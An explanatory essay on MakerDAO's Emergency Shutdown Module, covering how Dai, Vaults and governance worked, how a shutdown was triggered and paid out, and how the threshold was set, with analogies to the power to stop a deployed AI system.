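# MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown and the Power to Stop a Deployed AI System

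## What MakerDAO is and why it had a way to shut itself down

MakerDAO is the organisation behind Dai, a digital token with a target price of one US dollar. DAO stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, in which holders of a certain token vote on the rules and software carries out their decisions. The project began in 2015, renamed itself Sky in 2024 and replaced its voting token, MKR, with a new one, SKY, in 2025. Token holders still govern it by vote. A routine poll of 9 November 2026 passed with about 7 billion SKY in favour, according to MakerDAO's *Maker Governance* page.

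From November 2019, a minority of MKR holders could permanently shut down the system by giving up a set number of their tokens to a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM). They never did, and Sky disabled the module in May 2025 by setting the number of tokens needed to infinity (Sky, 2025).

The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because deployed AI systems may also need to be stopped quickly. A deployed AI system is a model that an operator, meaning the company or person in control of the machines, keeps running for other people to use. Many people can come to depend on such a system, as they can on Dai. MakerDAO had to decide in advance who could stop Dai and write that decision into code.

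### Dai, Vaults and the people who stand behind them

Dai runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. It runs as written whenever someone calls it, and no one can halt it or undo what it has done unless the code lets them. The Maker protocol is a set of smart contracts, so any power to stop it had to be in the code from the start or added later.

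Dai is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to hold its price at a fixed value. New Dai is issued as a loan. Sky describes the steps in its white paper, most of which dates from 2019. A borrower opens an account called a Vault and locks collateral in it, such as ether, Ethereum's own currency. The borrower then draws Dai worth less than the collateral. To get the collateral back, the borrower repays the Dai plus a stability fee, which works like an interest rate. Dai holders, the other group of users, buy the token on an exchange or accept it as payment, and may never open a Vault.

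Borrowers must post extra collateral because its price can fall. Each type of Vault has a minimum ratio of collateral to debt, and when a Vault drops below it, the protocol seizes the collateral and auctions it. In an example from Sky's white paper, a bidder offers 5,000 Dai, enough to cover the debt and a penalty, for 50 ether. Bidders then compete to accept less ether for the same 5,000 Dai. If the lowest bid is 40 ether, the remaining 10 go back to the borrower.

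Suppose instead that the highest bid for all 50 ether had been 4,000 Dai. The auction would have fallen 1,000 Dai short of what the borrower owed, including the penalty, and the protocol would have taken on that shortfall as its own debt. The protocol covers such debt first from a reserve funded by stability fees and penalties. If the reserve runs out, it creates new MKR and sells it for Dai. This dilutes existing MKR holders, much as a company dilutes its shareholders when it issues new shares to cover a loss. When the reserve exceeds a limit, the protocol uses the surplus Dai to buy MKR and destroys it, so each remaining token represents a larger share of the total.

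MKR holders therefore profited from fees and were supposed to pay for bad debts. Sky gives this as the reason they could be trusted to vote carefully: reckless lending would come out of their own pockets. The argument has a gap, and it sits exactly where a shutdown would occur. In MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*, the stated rule is that after a shutdown any shortfall passes from MKR holders to Dai holders, since MKR might by then be worthless and there would be no point in trying to sell more of it. (Sky switched off the auctions of new MKR in the same proposal of May 2025 that disabled the ESM.)

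### What MKR holders decided, and how long they had to wait

MKR holders used executive votes to choose which assets counted as collateral, how much Dai borrowers could draw against each, what fees to charge and which sources of price data to trust. Anyone could publish a proposal, written as a small program. Holders locked their MKR in a voting contract and voted for the proposal they preferred, with one vote per token. The proposal with the most votes gained administrative access to the protocol. Voting never closed, and holders could move their votes at any time.

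In December 2019, a few weeks after the launch of the version of Dai that accepts many types of collateral, winning proposals took effect immediately. Micah Zoltu, an Ethereum developer, pointed out that anyone with enough MKR could therefore write a proposal that sent all the collateral to themselves, vote for it and run it before anyone else could react, according to The Block's *MakerDAO proposes new security feature to prevent losing all its collateral*. MakerDAO responded with a poll on a 24-hour waiting period, listed in its *Governance Polls*.

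The delay took effect only in February 2020, after a second warning. For *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), researchers simulated the attack using the state of Ethereum on 7 February and told the Maker team that it was feasible. On 18 February they added that flash loans made it more dangerous. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single transaction, so someone with little money can briefly control a very large sum. On 21 February MakerDAO announced that the 24-hour delay was active.

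An attack on another project, the Beanstalk protocol, later showed that the worry was sound. Kiayias and Lazos (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of how blockchains govern themselves, describe how the attacker used a flash loan to get a majority of the voting tokens, passed a malicious proposal and carried it out quickly. The voting machinery worked properly, they note, but the votes did not belong to people with a stake in the project. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, put the incident at $182 million.

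The length of the governance delay has changed several times since 2020, because a long delay gives people time to notice a hostile proposal but also holds up legitimate fixes. During a market emergency in March 2023, MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) cut the delay from 48 hours to 16 so that governance could react faster. In February 2025, Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) shortened it from 30 hours to 18. This time the stated reason was possible governance attacks, which is odd because MakerDAO's own guidance was to lengthen the delay when the risk of attack rose. By mid-May, Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (2025) had returned it to 48 hours.

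### What the shutdown was for

Before the ESM existed, MakerDAO first tested the idea, then called Global Settlement, on prototypes of Dai as a way to move users from one version of the system to the next. An early MakerDAO post also described it as "the first line of defense against hackers", but later documents described it as the last resort.

Together, those documents give four reasons for a shutdown. The first is malicious governance, the case Zoltu had in mind, in which whoever controls the vote uses it to rob users. The second is a critical bug or a hack, such as a flaw that lets an outsider take collateral. The third is what MakerDAO calls long-term market irrationality, in which Dai stays away from a dollar despite changes in interest rates and the sale of new MKR. Closing the system would then let holders trade their Dai for collateral at the target price, regardless of the market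 price. The fourth is a planned upgrade rather than an emergency. MakerDAO said before the 2019 launch that it would warn users before an upgrade and move the assets to the new system before closing the old one.

These occasions do not all call for the same trigger. MakerDAO allowed a majority of voters to close an old version by executive vote, with days of notice. A minority needs its own way to trigger a shutdown only if the majority is the danger or there is no time to wait out the governance delay. The developers saw it roughly this way. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the technical page on the ESM, lists only two intended uses, which are responding to malicious governance and to the exploitation of a critical bug.

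Malicious governance is a stronger reason than bugs to have an emergency shutdown. MakerDAO had another remedy for bugs, the "dark spell", which let it put through a repair without revealing the flaw to thieves during the delay before the repair took effect. But if the thieves controlled the vote, they would not approve a repair.

### A surrender of tokens that closed the system

People often describe the ESM as a vote to pause MakerDAO. Both halves of that are wrong, though the mistake is easy to make.

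Voters in an executive vote lock up their tokens but still own them and can take them back. Holders who put MKR into the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) lost it permanently, even if too few others joined and no shutdown followed. The contract counted only deposits in favour of a shutdown, with no way to deposit against one, and once the total reached the threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. People confuse the ESM with a vote partly because an executive vote could also shut the system down, and partly because MakerDAO often called the people who used the ESM "MKR voters". Elem and Talmon likewise classify the ESM as a governance process, alongside votes to pause, upgrade or settle a protocol.

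A shutdown could not serve as a temporary pause because it was irreversible. New borrowing stopped, the contracts fixed the final prices of the collateral, and users collected what the system owed them. MakerDAO planned for a relaunch, and in 2019 it promised to rehearse one regularly. But a relaunch meant a new set of contracts, in which borrowers would open new Vaults and holders would obtain a new Dai token.

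### Pausing, shutting down, vetoing and leaving

MakerDAO had several separate ways to deal with a system that had gone wrong, and the ESM was one of them. People discussing "the power to stop" tend to treat such methods as one.

| Power | What happens | How it worked at MakerDAO | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A function, or the whole system, stops for a time | Token holders could freeze price feeds or liquidations without waiting for the governance delay | Yes, by switching it back on |
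| Shutdown | The system stops for good and pays out what it owes | Holders surrendered MKR to the ESM, or passed an executive vote | No. A successor has to start afresh |
| Veto | A change that has won its vote never takes effect | Holders passed a cancelling proposal before the delay ran out | Yes, by proposing the change again |
| Exit | One user leaves and the system carries on | Dai holders sold their Dai. Vault owners repaid their loans and took back their collateral | Yes, by coming back |

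All four appear in MakerDAO's *Governance Pause Delay*, the manual page on the waiting period that connects them. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such organisations distribute authority, points out that a waiting period protects people only if someone can use it to cancel, veto or pause the change before it takes effect. MakerDAO therefore advised basing the delay on how long honest holders would need to gather enough MKR to cancel a hostile proposal.

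The veto could fail against an attacker with more tokens than the defenders could muster, because a cancelling proposal was itself an executive vote. It skipped the delay, but it still needed more support than any rival, including the proposal it was meant to cancel. A minority of all MKR could achieve that against a smaller attacker, or against one who acted while most holders weren't paying attention. The ESM would work even against a larger attacker, because it required only that enough holders pay the price, however many opposed them. In the same month that Sky disabled the ESM, it strengthened the veto with a tool that ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Protego Smart Contracts* (2025) describes as a standard way to drop proposals already waiting to take effect. The tool made cancelling easier to organise but didn't help defenders who were outvoted.

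Leaving is the gentlest remedy for one Dai holder with a day's warning, but it works badly when many want to leave at once. A holder can leave only by finding a buyer, who then carries the risk, and if everyone tries to sell on the same afternoon, the price collapses. A shutdown in effect let all the users leave together, with every holder receiving the same share of the collateral per Dai whether they claimed early or late.

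Pauses differ from shutdowns in breadth as well as permanence. Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by how much of a system they affect, from a whole blockchain down to a single account, and by who can use them. They place the ESM among measures that affect an entire protocol. Among measures that affect one feature, they list MakerDAO's decision in March 2023 to suspend the facility through which users swapped Dai for USDC, another dollar stablecoin, while the rest of MakerDAO kept running. Their scheme doesn't sort measures by permanence, so it groups temporary pauses of a whole protocol with final closures. The difference matters greatly to people who depend on a system, because a mistaken pause can be reversed.

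The same four powers exist for a deployed AI system. An operator can take a model offline temporarily or retire it permanently. Someone with the authority to do so can block a new version before its release, and a customer can cancel the service and go elsewhere. But MakerDAO's way of enforcing a shutdown has no ready counterpart in AI. Once MKR holders had deposited enough tokens in the ESM, the contracts would have closed the system without anyone's permission. An AI model runs on machines that belong to somebody, so outsiders who want it stopped must persuade or compel whoever controls those machines.

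## How the shutdown was triggered and what it did

The ESM was a small contract with permission to call the shutdown function in a second contract, End. End contained the instructions for winding up the system and paying people out.

A holder who wanted a shutdown first gave the ESM permission to take MKR from their wallet, then called `join` with the number of tokens to deposit. MakerDAO's command-line guide suggests starting with a tenth of an MKR to check that deposits work, though the holder would lose that tenth too. `join` moved the tokens into the ESM, which had no function for returning them, and a separate function, `burn`, destroyed them. MakerDAO often described this less precisely, saying the tokens were burnt on deposit.

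The ESM kept a running total of deposits, `Sum`, and compared it with the threshold, `min`, which MKR holders set by executive vote. The threshold started at 50,000 MKR and rose over time. For example, MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed raising it from 100,000 to 150,000. Once `Sum` reached `min`, anyone could call `fire`, even if they had never owned MKR. `fire` called `End.cage`, which stopped the system immediately, without any governance delay.

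The other route, an executive vote, cost holders no tokens, but they had to wait out the governance delay, during which voters could withdraw the order. Before the 2019 launch, MakerDAO described a third trigger, in which MKR voters would appoint "Emergency Oracles" that could each shut down the system alone after spotting a bug or a governance attack. Later manuals mention only the ESM and the executive vote.

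### The race against a hostile majority

Stopping the system alone might not have defeated a hostile majority, because winning proposals had administrative access to the protocol's contracts. The ESM therefore had another function, `denyProxy`, which removed governance's access to a chosen contract. Anyone could call it once deposits had reached the threshold.

Governance could then no longer help if the shutdown itself went wrong, a drawback the developers acknowledge in their notes to the code (Ecosyste.ms, *Emergency Shutdown Module*). They expected a module with this power to also work against most critical bugs, except a bug in the shutdown process that only governance could work around.

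Governance could also disable the ESM before it was triggered. An executive vote could remove its permissions and switch it off with a function called `cage`, which has the same name as a function in End. MakerDAO's *ESM* therefore warns holders not to deposit a few tokens as a signal and hope that others follow. Deposits were public, so a hostile majority would see them and disable the module before the total reached the threshold. An honest majority might do the same to keep out trolls, and then install a new ESM with a total of zero. The early depositors would have lost their tokens without triggering a shutdown. *ESM* advises holders to line up the full amount first, ideally through a contract that hides how much people have pledged and who they are.

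Disarming the ESM required an executive vote, which took effect only after the governance delay, whereas `fire` worked immediately. A minority with its tokens ready could therefore trigger the shutdown before the ESM was disarmed, if it noticed the hostile proposal in time.

Some hostile proposals would have been hard to notice. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Cure Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit of a component that MakerDAO was adding to the shutdown process, found that governance could block a shutdown by closing this component early. `End.cage` closes the protocol's components one after another, and the whole call would fail if this one had already closed. MakerDAO accepted the risk, replying that other components had the same weakness and that voters needed to evaluate each proposal carefully. That answer is reasonable if the voters are honest, but the ESM existed for the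 case in which they weren't.

### How the system would pay people out

The Maker Foundation, which developed the early protocol, ran the shutdown process on test copies of multi-collateral Dai, including some on the main Ethereum network. Nobody ever ran it on the Dai that people were using. MakerDAO's *End* documents the functions involved, roughly in this order:

1. `cage()` freezes the system. Nobody can open a Vault, add collateral, draw Dai or repay it. Liquidations stop, and stability fees and the interest on saved Dai fall to zero.
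2. `cage(ilk)` takes the final price of one type of collateral (an `ilk`) from the protocol's price feed.
3. `skip` cancels an auction of seized collateral.
4. `skim` cancels one Vault's debt and takes collateral of equal value at the final price, or all of the Vault's collateral if there isn't enough.
5. `free` lets the Vault's owner withdraw whatever is left, straight away.
6. `thaw` records the total amount of Dai once a waiting period is over.
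7. `flow` calculates how much of one type of collateral each Dai redeems.
8. `pack` locks a holder's Dai, and `cash` pays out collateral in exchange for it.

Interest on saved Dai had to stop because MakerDAO paid it in new Dai. If more Dai were created after `thaw` had counted the total, claims would exceed the collateral, and the last people to claim would get nothing.

Auctions can also change the total. While bidders for seized collateral are still raising their offers of Dai, anyone can cancel the auction. The highest bidder then gets their Dai back, the collateral returns to the Vault, and the liquidation penalty is added to the Vault's debt. Once bidders are competing to accept less collateral, the auction has already raised the required Dai, so it continues until it finishes. Auctions of new MKR and of surplus Dai stop, and bidders can reclaim their bids.

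The waiting period gives people time to finish this work. In 2019 MakerDAO expected it to last about 48 hours, although its later documentation suggests that five minutes could be enough. If governance set the period too short, `thaw` could run while auctions were still open, and every payout would be calculated from a wrong total. If it set the period to the maximum, `thaw` might never run and Dai holders would get nothing. Nobody could correct the setting after a shutdown had begun.

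The contracts don't carry out these steps automatically, so someone has to call each function for each Vault and each type of collateral. MakerDAO's *Cage Keeper* describes a bot that the developers wrote to make these calls. It finds Vaults whose debt exceeds their collateral, settles them, cancels auctions, and calls `thaw` and `flow` when the waiting period ends.

Dai holders would have had to claim each type of collateral in a separate transaction and pay a fee each time, which could have cost a small holder a noticeable part of the payout. MakerDAO expected traders to buy Dai from small holders, perhaps at a slight discount, and claim the collateral in bulk. It also expected that large amounts of Dai would never be redeemed.

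### What one Dai would redeem

For each type of collateral, the End contract calculates:

**fix = (Art × rate × tag − gap) / debt**

`fix` is the amount of collateral that one Dai redeems. `Art` × `rate` is the total that Vaults of this type owe in Dai, including fees. `tag` is the amount of collateral worth one Dai at the final price, and `gap` is the collateral missing from Vaults that hold less than they owe. `debt` is all the Dai in the system, whichever type of Vault it came from. The formula divides the collateral collected from these Vaults equally across all Dai.

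Suppose ether is the only collateral and its price is $2,000. One Dai is then worth 0.0005 ETH, which is the value of `tag`. There are two Vaults, and the price has fallen too fast for the protocol to liquidate Vault B.

| | Vault A | Vault B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 10 ETH | 4 ETH | 14 ETH |
| Debt | 10,000 Dai | 10,000 Dai | 20,000 Dai |
| Collateral needed to cover the debt | 5 ETH | 5 ETH | 10 ETH |
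| Collateral taken | 5 ETH | 4 ETH | 9 ETH |
| Missing collateral (`gap`) | 0 | 1 ETH | 1 ETH |
| Returned to the owner | 5 ETH | 0 | 5 ETH |

The owner of Vault A recovers 5 ETH. The other 9 ETH back 20,000 Dai, so holders can redeem each Dai for (20,000 × 0.0005 − 1) / 20,000 = 0.00045 ETH, or $0.90.

The formula fits MakerDAO's description of the process, apart from two imprecise statements in the documentation. One is in the glossary of *End*, which defines `tag` as a price per collateral type. That would make it $2,000 here. But the code in *Emergency Shutdown Design Patterns for Integrations*, MakerDAO's guide for developers whose products use Dai, divides Dai's target price by the collateral's price, which gives 0.0005, as in the example.

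The other loose statement concerns the reserve that the protocol builds up from fees. MakerDAO says that if surplus in the reserve equals 10% of the system's debt, Dai holders receive 10% more collateral. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 Dai are in the reserve. `thaw` can't run until someone has cancelled that surplus, which leaves 18,000 Dai to share the 9 ETH. Each then redeems 0.0005 ETH, or exactly one dollar. That is 11% more than before, so MakerDAO's figure is a slight understatement. (The component that ChainSecurity audited makes a similar adjustment. It subtracts Dai that is stuck on its way between blockchains and can't claim anything.)

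### Who would bear the losses

The two Vaults together hold $28,000 of ether against $20,000 of Dai, but Dai holders still lose a tenth of their money. MakerDAO designed End to work this way. If End gave Dai holders priority, it would take one more ether from Vault A, and each Dai would be redeemable for a full dollar.

MakerDAO defended the choice partly as consistent with normal operation, when careful borrowers don't pay for careless ones. It also argued that borrowers would accept higher fees if they knew that other people's bad debts couldn't reduce their collateral. Its best argument was that if the owner of Vault A expected to pay for Vault B, they would withdraw their spare collateral as soon as a shutdown seemed likely, leaving less collateral to back the Dai when it came. Still, Dai holders had no more control over Vault B than the owner of Vault A did.

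When Dai is backed by several types of collateral, holders redeem each Dai for a little of every type. A surplus of one type doesn't make up for a shortage of another, so a collapse in a single asset would reduce what every Dai holder received.

Dai holders also bear the risk of later price changes, because `fix` is an amount of ether rather than of dollars. Suppose ether falls by 20%, to $1,600, during the waiting period. Someone with 1,000 Dai still receives 0.45 ETH, now worth $720 instead of $900. They lose $280 in total, $100 from Vault B's shortfall and $180 from the later fall in ether. The owner of Vault A could have withdrawn 5 ETH on the first day and sold it before the price dropped. If ether rose instead, the Dai holder would break even at about $2,222.

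Prices seem more likely to fall than rise in an emergency, and MakerDAO warned that a shutdown could itself cause a crash across all types of collateral as people sold. The damage could spread to other applications that treated Dai as a dollar. A lending service with a price of $1 written into its code would still value the 1,000 Dai at $1,000, and people could borrow against it at that value. Sky expected significant disruption of this kind.

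The outcome of a shutdown depends on the final price being right. Sky lists manipulation of the price feeds among the attacks that could justify a shutdown, but the documentation for End says that false prices would do their damage too quickly for a shutdown to help, and that a shutdown could even make the attack profitable.

Suppose an attacker gets the feed to report ether at $1,000 when its real price is $2,000. `tag` doubles to 0.001, so each Vault appears to owe 10 ETH. End takes all 14 ETH, and each Dai redeems 0.0007 ETH, worth $1.40 at the real price. An attacker who had bought Dai at $1 beforehand would make 40 cents on each, at the expense of Vault A's owner. If the false price is too high, the attacker instead draws far too much Dai against the overvalued collateral and then redeems it for a share of everyone else's collateral.

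### The closing of single-collateral Dai in 2020

MakerDAO shut down one live system that the public had been using, the first version of Dai, which accepted only ether as collateral. A version that accepted many types of collateral launched in November 2019. The two ran side by side so that users could move across, and MakerDAO closed the old one in May 2020. Sky had earlier given this change as an example of an upgrade that would call for a shutdown. The developers had also practised with three live runs on earlier prototypes.

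The old system paid people out in the opposite order, with Dai holders before Vault owners. According to its manual page, *Global Settlement*, an administrator stopped the system at a price they chose or at the last price from the feed. The contracts then set aside enough collateral for Dai holders to redeem their Dai at face value, and Vault owners shared the rest. In the example above, Dai holders would have received 10 ETH and Vault owners 4.

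The closing in 2020 is therefore good evidence that MakerDAO could wind up an old version in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle an emergency. Users had months of notice and a new system to move to, there was one type of collateral to price, and nobody was trying to steal it. No one had to give up MKR through the ESM either.

The shutdown also showed how long a settlement can take when people have to make their own claims. Users were still collecting what belonged to them more than four years later. Etherscan's transaction list for the old Vault contract (2017) includes a call to settle a Vault on 11 August 2024 and another to withdraw collateral on 6 September.

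### Collateral that is not on the blockchain

The End contract can pay out ether because the protocol's contracts hold it. MakerDAO later also accepted tokens that represented assets outside those contracts, such as loans to businesses. After a shutdown, Dai holders would have received these tokens, each representing a fraction of the underlying asset.

Suppose a $10 million loan backs part of a total supply of 100 million Dai. Someone with 1,000 Dai would receive tokens for $100 of that loan. The contracts could divide up the tokens, but they couldn't collect the loan or find a buyer for it. The holder would have to rely on whoever managed the loan, and if necessary on a court, to do that. The final price would also be less reliable, because a private loan has no market price to read from a feed.

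MakerDAO points out in *Emergency Shutdown Design Patterns for Integrations* that a shutdown would instantly spread ownership of the borrowers' asset from a small group to a very large number of Dai holders. It admitted that this might deter such borrowers from using the protocol at all. It hoped most Dai holders would sell their Dai to traders instead of claiming the tokens themselves, which would at least reduce the number of owners.

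MakerDAO's guide includes a possible remedy called debt substitution, first proposed for Tinlake, Centrifuge's system for financing real-world assets. After a shutdown, the borrower would have a fixed time to hand over stablecoins worth as much as the debt and keep the asset whole. Dai holders would receive the asset itself only if the borrower failed to do so. The borrower would have to find a large sum at short notice, probably during a crisis. End offered no such grace period, since anyone could call `skim` on a Vault as soon as its collateral had a final price. When MakerDAO archived the guide in October 2024, it still described debt substitution as a proposal that nobody had built.

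### Starting again

The Maker code is open source, so anyone could have launched a new copy after a shutdown. MakerDAO expected its token holders to choose the official copy, and said developers could set up the new contracts during the old system's waiting period. How soon the new system could open to users would depend on how long it took to find and remove the cause of the shutdown.

Sky outlined what should change in each case. After a governance attack, the new system would exclude the attackers' MKR and return the tokens the defenders had put into the ESM. After an attack on the price feeds, it would use new feeds and also return the tokens put into the ESM. After a market collapse, MKR voters would decide how to redesign the system. If the shutdown had been unjustified, the new system would exclude the holders who had triggered it.

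That last penalty, exclusion, would take from those holders only a possible refund and any MKR they had kept, because they would already have lost the tokens they deposited. Refunds for defenders were uncertain too. After a bug, the remaining MKR holders could vote to create new tokens for the people who had triggered the shutdown, but they didn't have to. After a governance attack, the attackers would control that vote, so the defenders could recover their tokens only in a new copy that other people agreed to use.

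Several groups might also launch rival copies of the system. Sky said the market and the system's users would choose one, based on whether its creators had made unwarranted changes to the code or to the distribution of MKR. Each copy would start with no collateral. Vault owners could move their ether to a copy themselves, but a business that had borrowed against a loan or a building would probably have needed new legal agreements, and it could offer the same asset to only one copy.

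## How large a minority should be able to stop the system

Even a shutdown that went to plan would have disrupted everyone who used Dai. The amount of MKR needed to trigger one had to be high enough to stop an attacker or a few mistaken holders from closing a healthy system, but low enough for honest holders to gather it before a thief emptied the system. MakerDAO set a single threshold, which it raised tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

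### From 50,000 MKR to 500,000

| Date | Threshold (MKR) | Share of all MKR |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 50,000 | About 5% |
| April 2021 | 75,000 | About 7.5% |
| February 2022 | 100,000 | About 10% |
| May 2022 | 150,000 | Over 15% |
| By November 2024 | 300,000 | Over 30% |
| After the vote of 28 November 2024 | 500,000 | Almost certainly over 50% |
| May 2025 | Infinite | Out of reach |

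In October 2021 Rune Christensen, MakerDAO's co-founder, proposed doubling the threshold to 150,000 tokens and lengthening the governance delay from two days to four. The changes went together because defenders who need more tokens also need more time to find them. Developers and token holders debated the idea on a call that month, transcribed in MakerDAO's *Episode 163* (2021). Supporters of a higher threshold said that MakerDAO became a more tempting target as it grew, and that maturing crypto markets made an attack easier to finance.

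Several people on the call thought 150,000 MKR was too many. Holders had locked fewer than 200,000 MKR in the voting contract, and they voted with only 40,000 to 50,000 MKR in a typical week. Winning proposals rarely had the support of 150,000 MKR. One speaker thought the new figure would effectively disable the module, because defenders would have to get many venture capital funds to move their tokens at short notice.

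Another said that nobody could know the practical limit, because some MKR was lost or tied up elsewhere and some belonged to people who would never surrender it. If the threshold were set too high, a minority could no longer credibly threaten a shutdown. Losing that threat would matter even if nobody ever used the ESM, since a majority that fears a shutdown has a reason to listen to the minority.

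MakerDAO polled holders on both changes together in *Raise the ESM threshold and Increase the Governance Delay* (2021), but neither took effect at the time. The threshold rose to 100,000 in February 2022 and to Christensen's 150,000 in May. The delay was still 48 hours when MakerDAO voted on that last increase.

The threshold had reached 300,000 by 28 November 2024, when an executive vote proposed raising it to 500,000. The vote, Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024), bundled this with a dozen other changes. The proposal cited an earlier poll of token holders for several of those changes, but for the threshold it cited only the authorisation of the Governance Facilitators, the officials who run MakerDAO's votes, and gave no reason.

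### When the lever stopped belonging to a minority

In mid-2022, 150,000 MKR was more than 15% of the supply, so there were fewer than a million MKR. 500,000 MKR would be half the supply or less only if the supply had since grown back to a million, which is unlikely. The protocol created MKR when it had bad debts to cover, and the vote of November 2024 doubled the cap on its reserve to 120 million Dai, which doesn't suggest it was struggling with losses. Some holders had also exchanged their MKR for SKY, which the ESM didn't accept, although they could change it back.

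Holders of a minority of MKR therefore almost certainly lost the ability to trigger the ESM about six months before Sky disabled it. If an attacker had owned more than half of all MKR, everyone else combined would have held less than the 500,000 needed to trigger a shutdown. A group that did have 500,000 MKR could have won any executive vote and kept its tokens, so its only reason to surrender them to the ESM would have been to avoid the governance delay.

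The threshold was even higher relative to the amount of MKR that people voted with. In December 2024 the voting contract held 125,254 MKR, according to MakerDAO's *Maker Governance Voting Portal*, and the winning proposal had the support of 75,191. By April 2025 holders had locked up 204,878 MKR, still less than half of what a shutdown required. In October 2021 defenders would have had 48 hours to find 75,000 MKR before a hostile proposal took effect, but by February 2025 they would have had only 18 hours to find 500,000.

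The majority made all these changes by executive vote, so the people the ESM was meant to restrain decided how hard it was to use. They also had to remember to adjust the threshold as the token supply changed. A modified version of the module, published on GitHub as *Emergency Shutdown Module*, lets a separate program lower the threshold when tokens are destroyed and raise it when new ones are created. That would keep the required share of the supply roughly constant, though someone would still have to choose it.

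### The price of a profitable attack

The main financial argument for a high threshold was that an attacker could profit from a shutdown by shorting MKR. The attacker would borrow MKR and sell it, trigger the shutdown, then buy the tokens back after the price collapsed, repay the lender and keep the difference.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a mid-2022 study for MakerDAO, estimated the cost of an attack. It assumed that MKR would fall from $1,500 to $75 and that the attacker could borrow at most 110,000 MKR from lending services and exchanges.

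| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MKR surrendered to the ESM | 150,000 × $1,500 | −$225 million |
| Profit on the short | 110,000 × ($1,500 − $75) | +$156.75 million |
| Net result | | −$68.25 million |

The attacker breaks even when the cost of the surrendered tokens equals the profit on the short:

**threshold = 110,000 × 1,425 / 1,500 = 104,500 MKR**

With the same prices, an attack at the previous threshold of 100,000 would have made $6.75 million, so the May 2022 increase to 150,000 turned the attacker's small profit into a large loss. The study supports that increase, but it used market data from 7 June, after the vote, so it can't have been the reason for it.

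The break-even threshold depends on the percentage by which MKR's price falls, whatever its starting price. For an attacker who could borrow 110,000 MKR, the break-even threshold would be 55,000 MKR if the price halved. Even if the price fell to zero, the attacker would lose money at any threshold above 110,000 MKR. This is why the researchers' rule of thumb is to keep the threshold well above the amount of MKR available to borrow.

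Most of their simplifications favour the attacker. They ignored interest and the 5,000 MKR borrowing limit on Compound, a lending service. They also assumed the attacker could buy and sell without moving the price, although the market was so thin that selling 10,000 MKR could have halved the price. Buying 150,000 MKR would have pushed the price up before the attack, and buying back the borrowed tokens would have pushed it up again afterwards.

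The study overestimates how much money the attacker would need. The researchers estimated $390 million, with $225 million for the surrendered MKR and $165 million as security for the loan. But the attacker could surrender the 110,000 borrowed tokens instead of selling them, and buy only the other 40,000. They would then need only $225 million and, after repaying the loan with tokens bought at $75, would lose the same $68.25 million.

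A participant in the 2021 call, known as MakerMan, suggested that MKR should have to stay in a wallet for some time before anyone could use it in the ESM or a vote. This would make attacks with borrowed tokens harder, but it would also prevent honest people from using newly bought MKR to help stop a theft.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the attacker would short only MKR. Speakers on the call had pointed out that a shutdown could also lower the prices of ether and Dai, and that an attacker could short those too. Someone with a $1 billion short position in ether would recover the missing $68.25 million if ether fell by about 7%. The researchers acknowledged this possibility but thought Dai would probably stay near a dollar, because a shutdown was designed not to cause losses to Dai holders. That was too optimistic, because a shutdown could pass losses on to them.

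### Attackers who don't need a profit

A rival company might accept a loss of $68.25 million to destroy a competitor. One speaker on the call compared such a loss to a marketing budget. If the rival expected to gain $500 million in new business, the threshold would have to be about 438,000 MKR to deter it, assuming it could buy every token at $1,500. If it expected to gain $1 billion, the threshold would have to be about 771,000 MKR, more than three-quarters of all MKR, so a minority could no longer trigger a shutdown.

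The researchers admitted that a government might not care about the cost. It might not even have to pay, since it could force large holders to surrender their tokens. The price of MKR would then be no protection, and the system's safety would depend on how many people the government had to coerce. In 2022 the ten largest individual wallets together held enough MKR to meet the threshold, and some of them may have had the same owner.

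The researchers deliberately left out the harm from setting the threshold too high, because they thought it was unclear when anyone should use the ESM. That decision largely determines the result, because if a high threshold does no harm, there is no reason to stop raising it. They did suggest that MakerDAO consider disabling the module. But they also mentioned one of the harms. Delegates, who voted on behalf of other holders, couldn't surrender those holders' MKR, so the people who followed governance most closely would have had to find the owners first.

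### False halts and missed halts

A simple model includes both kinds of error. A false halt stops a system that should have been left running, and a missed halt fails to stop one that should have been stopped. Suppose ten holders have equal power and judge independently. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The system halts if at least *k* of the *n* holders want it to, which happens with probability

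**P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n**

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*, and *p* is the chance that a given holder wants a halt. Setting *p* to 0.1 gives the rate of false halts, and setting it to 0.7 gives the chance of stopping the system in a real emergency. One minus that chance is the rate of missed halts.

| Holders needed | False halt when all is well | Missed halt in an emergency |
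|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost nil |
| 3 | 7% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 15% |
| 8 | Almost nil | 62% |
| 10 | Almost nil | 97% |

If any one holder can stop the system, it will probably halt for no reason, and if eight must agree, it will probably keep running through a real emergency. When four or five must agree, the group makes far fewer errors of both kinds than any member would alone.

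The best number within that range depends on how common emergencies are and how harmful each error is. If holders face a hundred scares and only one is real, a rule of four would cause more than one false halt on average, a rule of five about 0.16, and a rule of six about 0.015. Six is the best choice if both errors are equally harmful, because almost all the scares are false, but five is better if missing an emergency is ten times as harmful as a false halt. MakerDAO never estimated these figures, and would have struggled to because it had no real emergency to learn from.

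### Why ten holders may count as one

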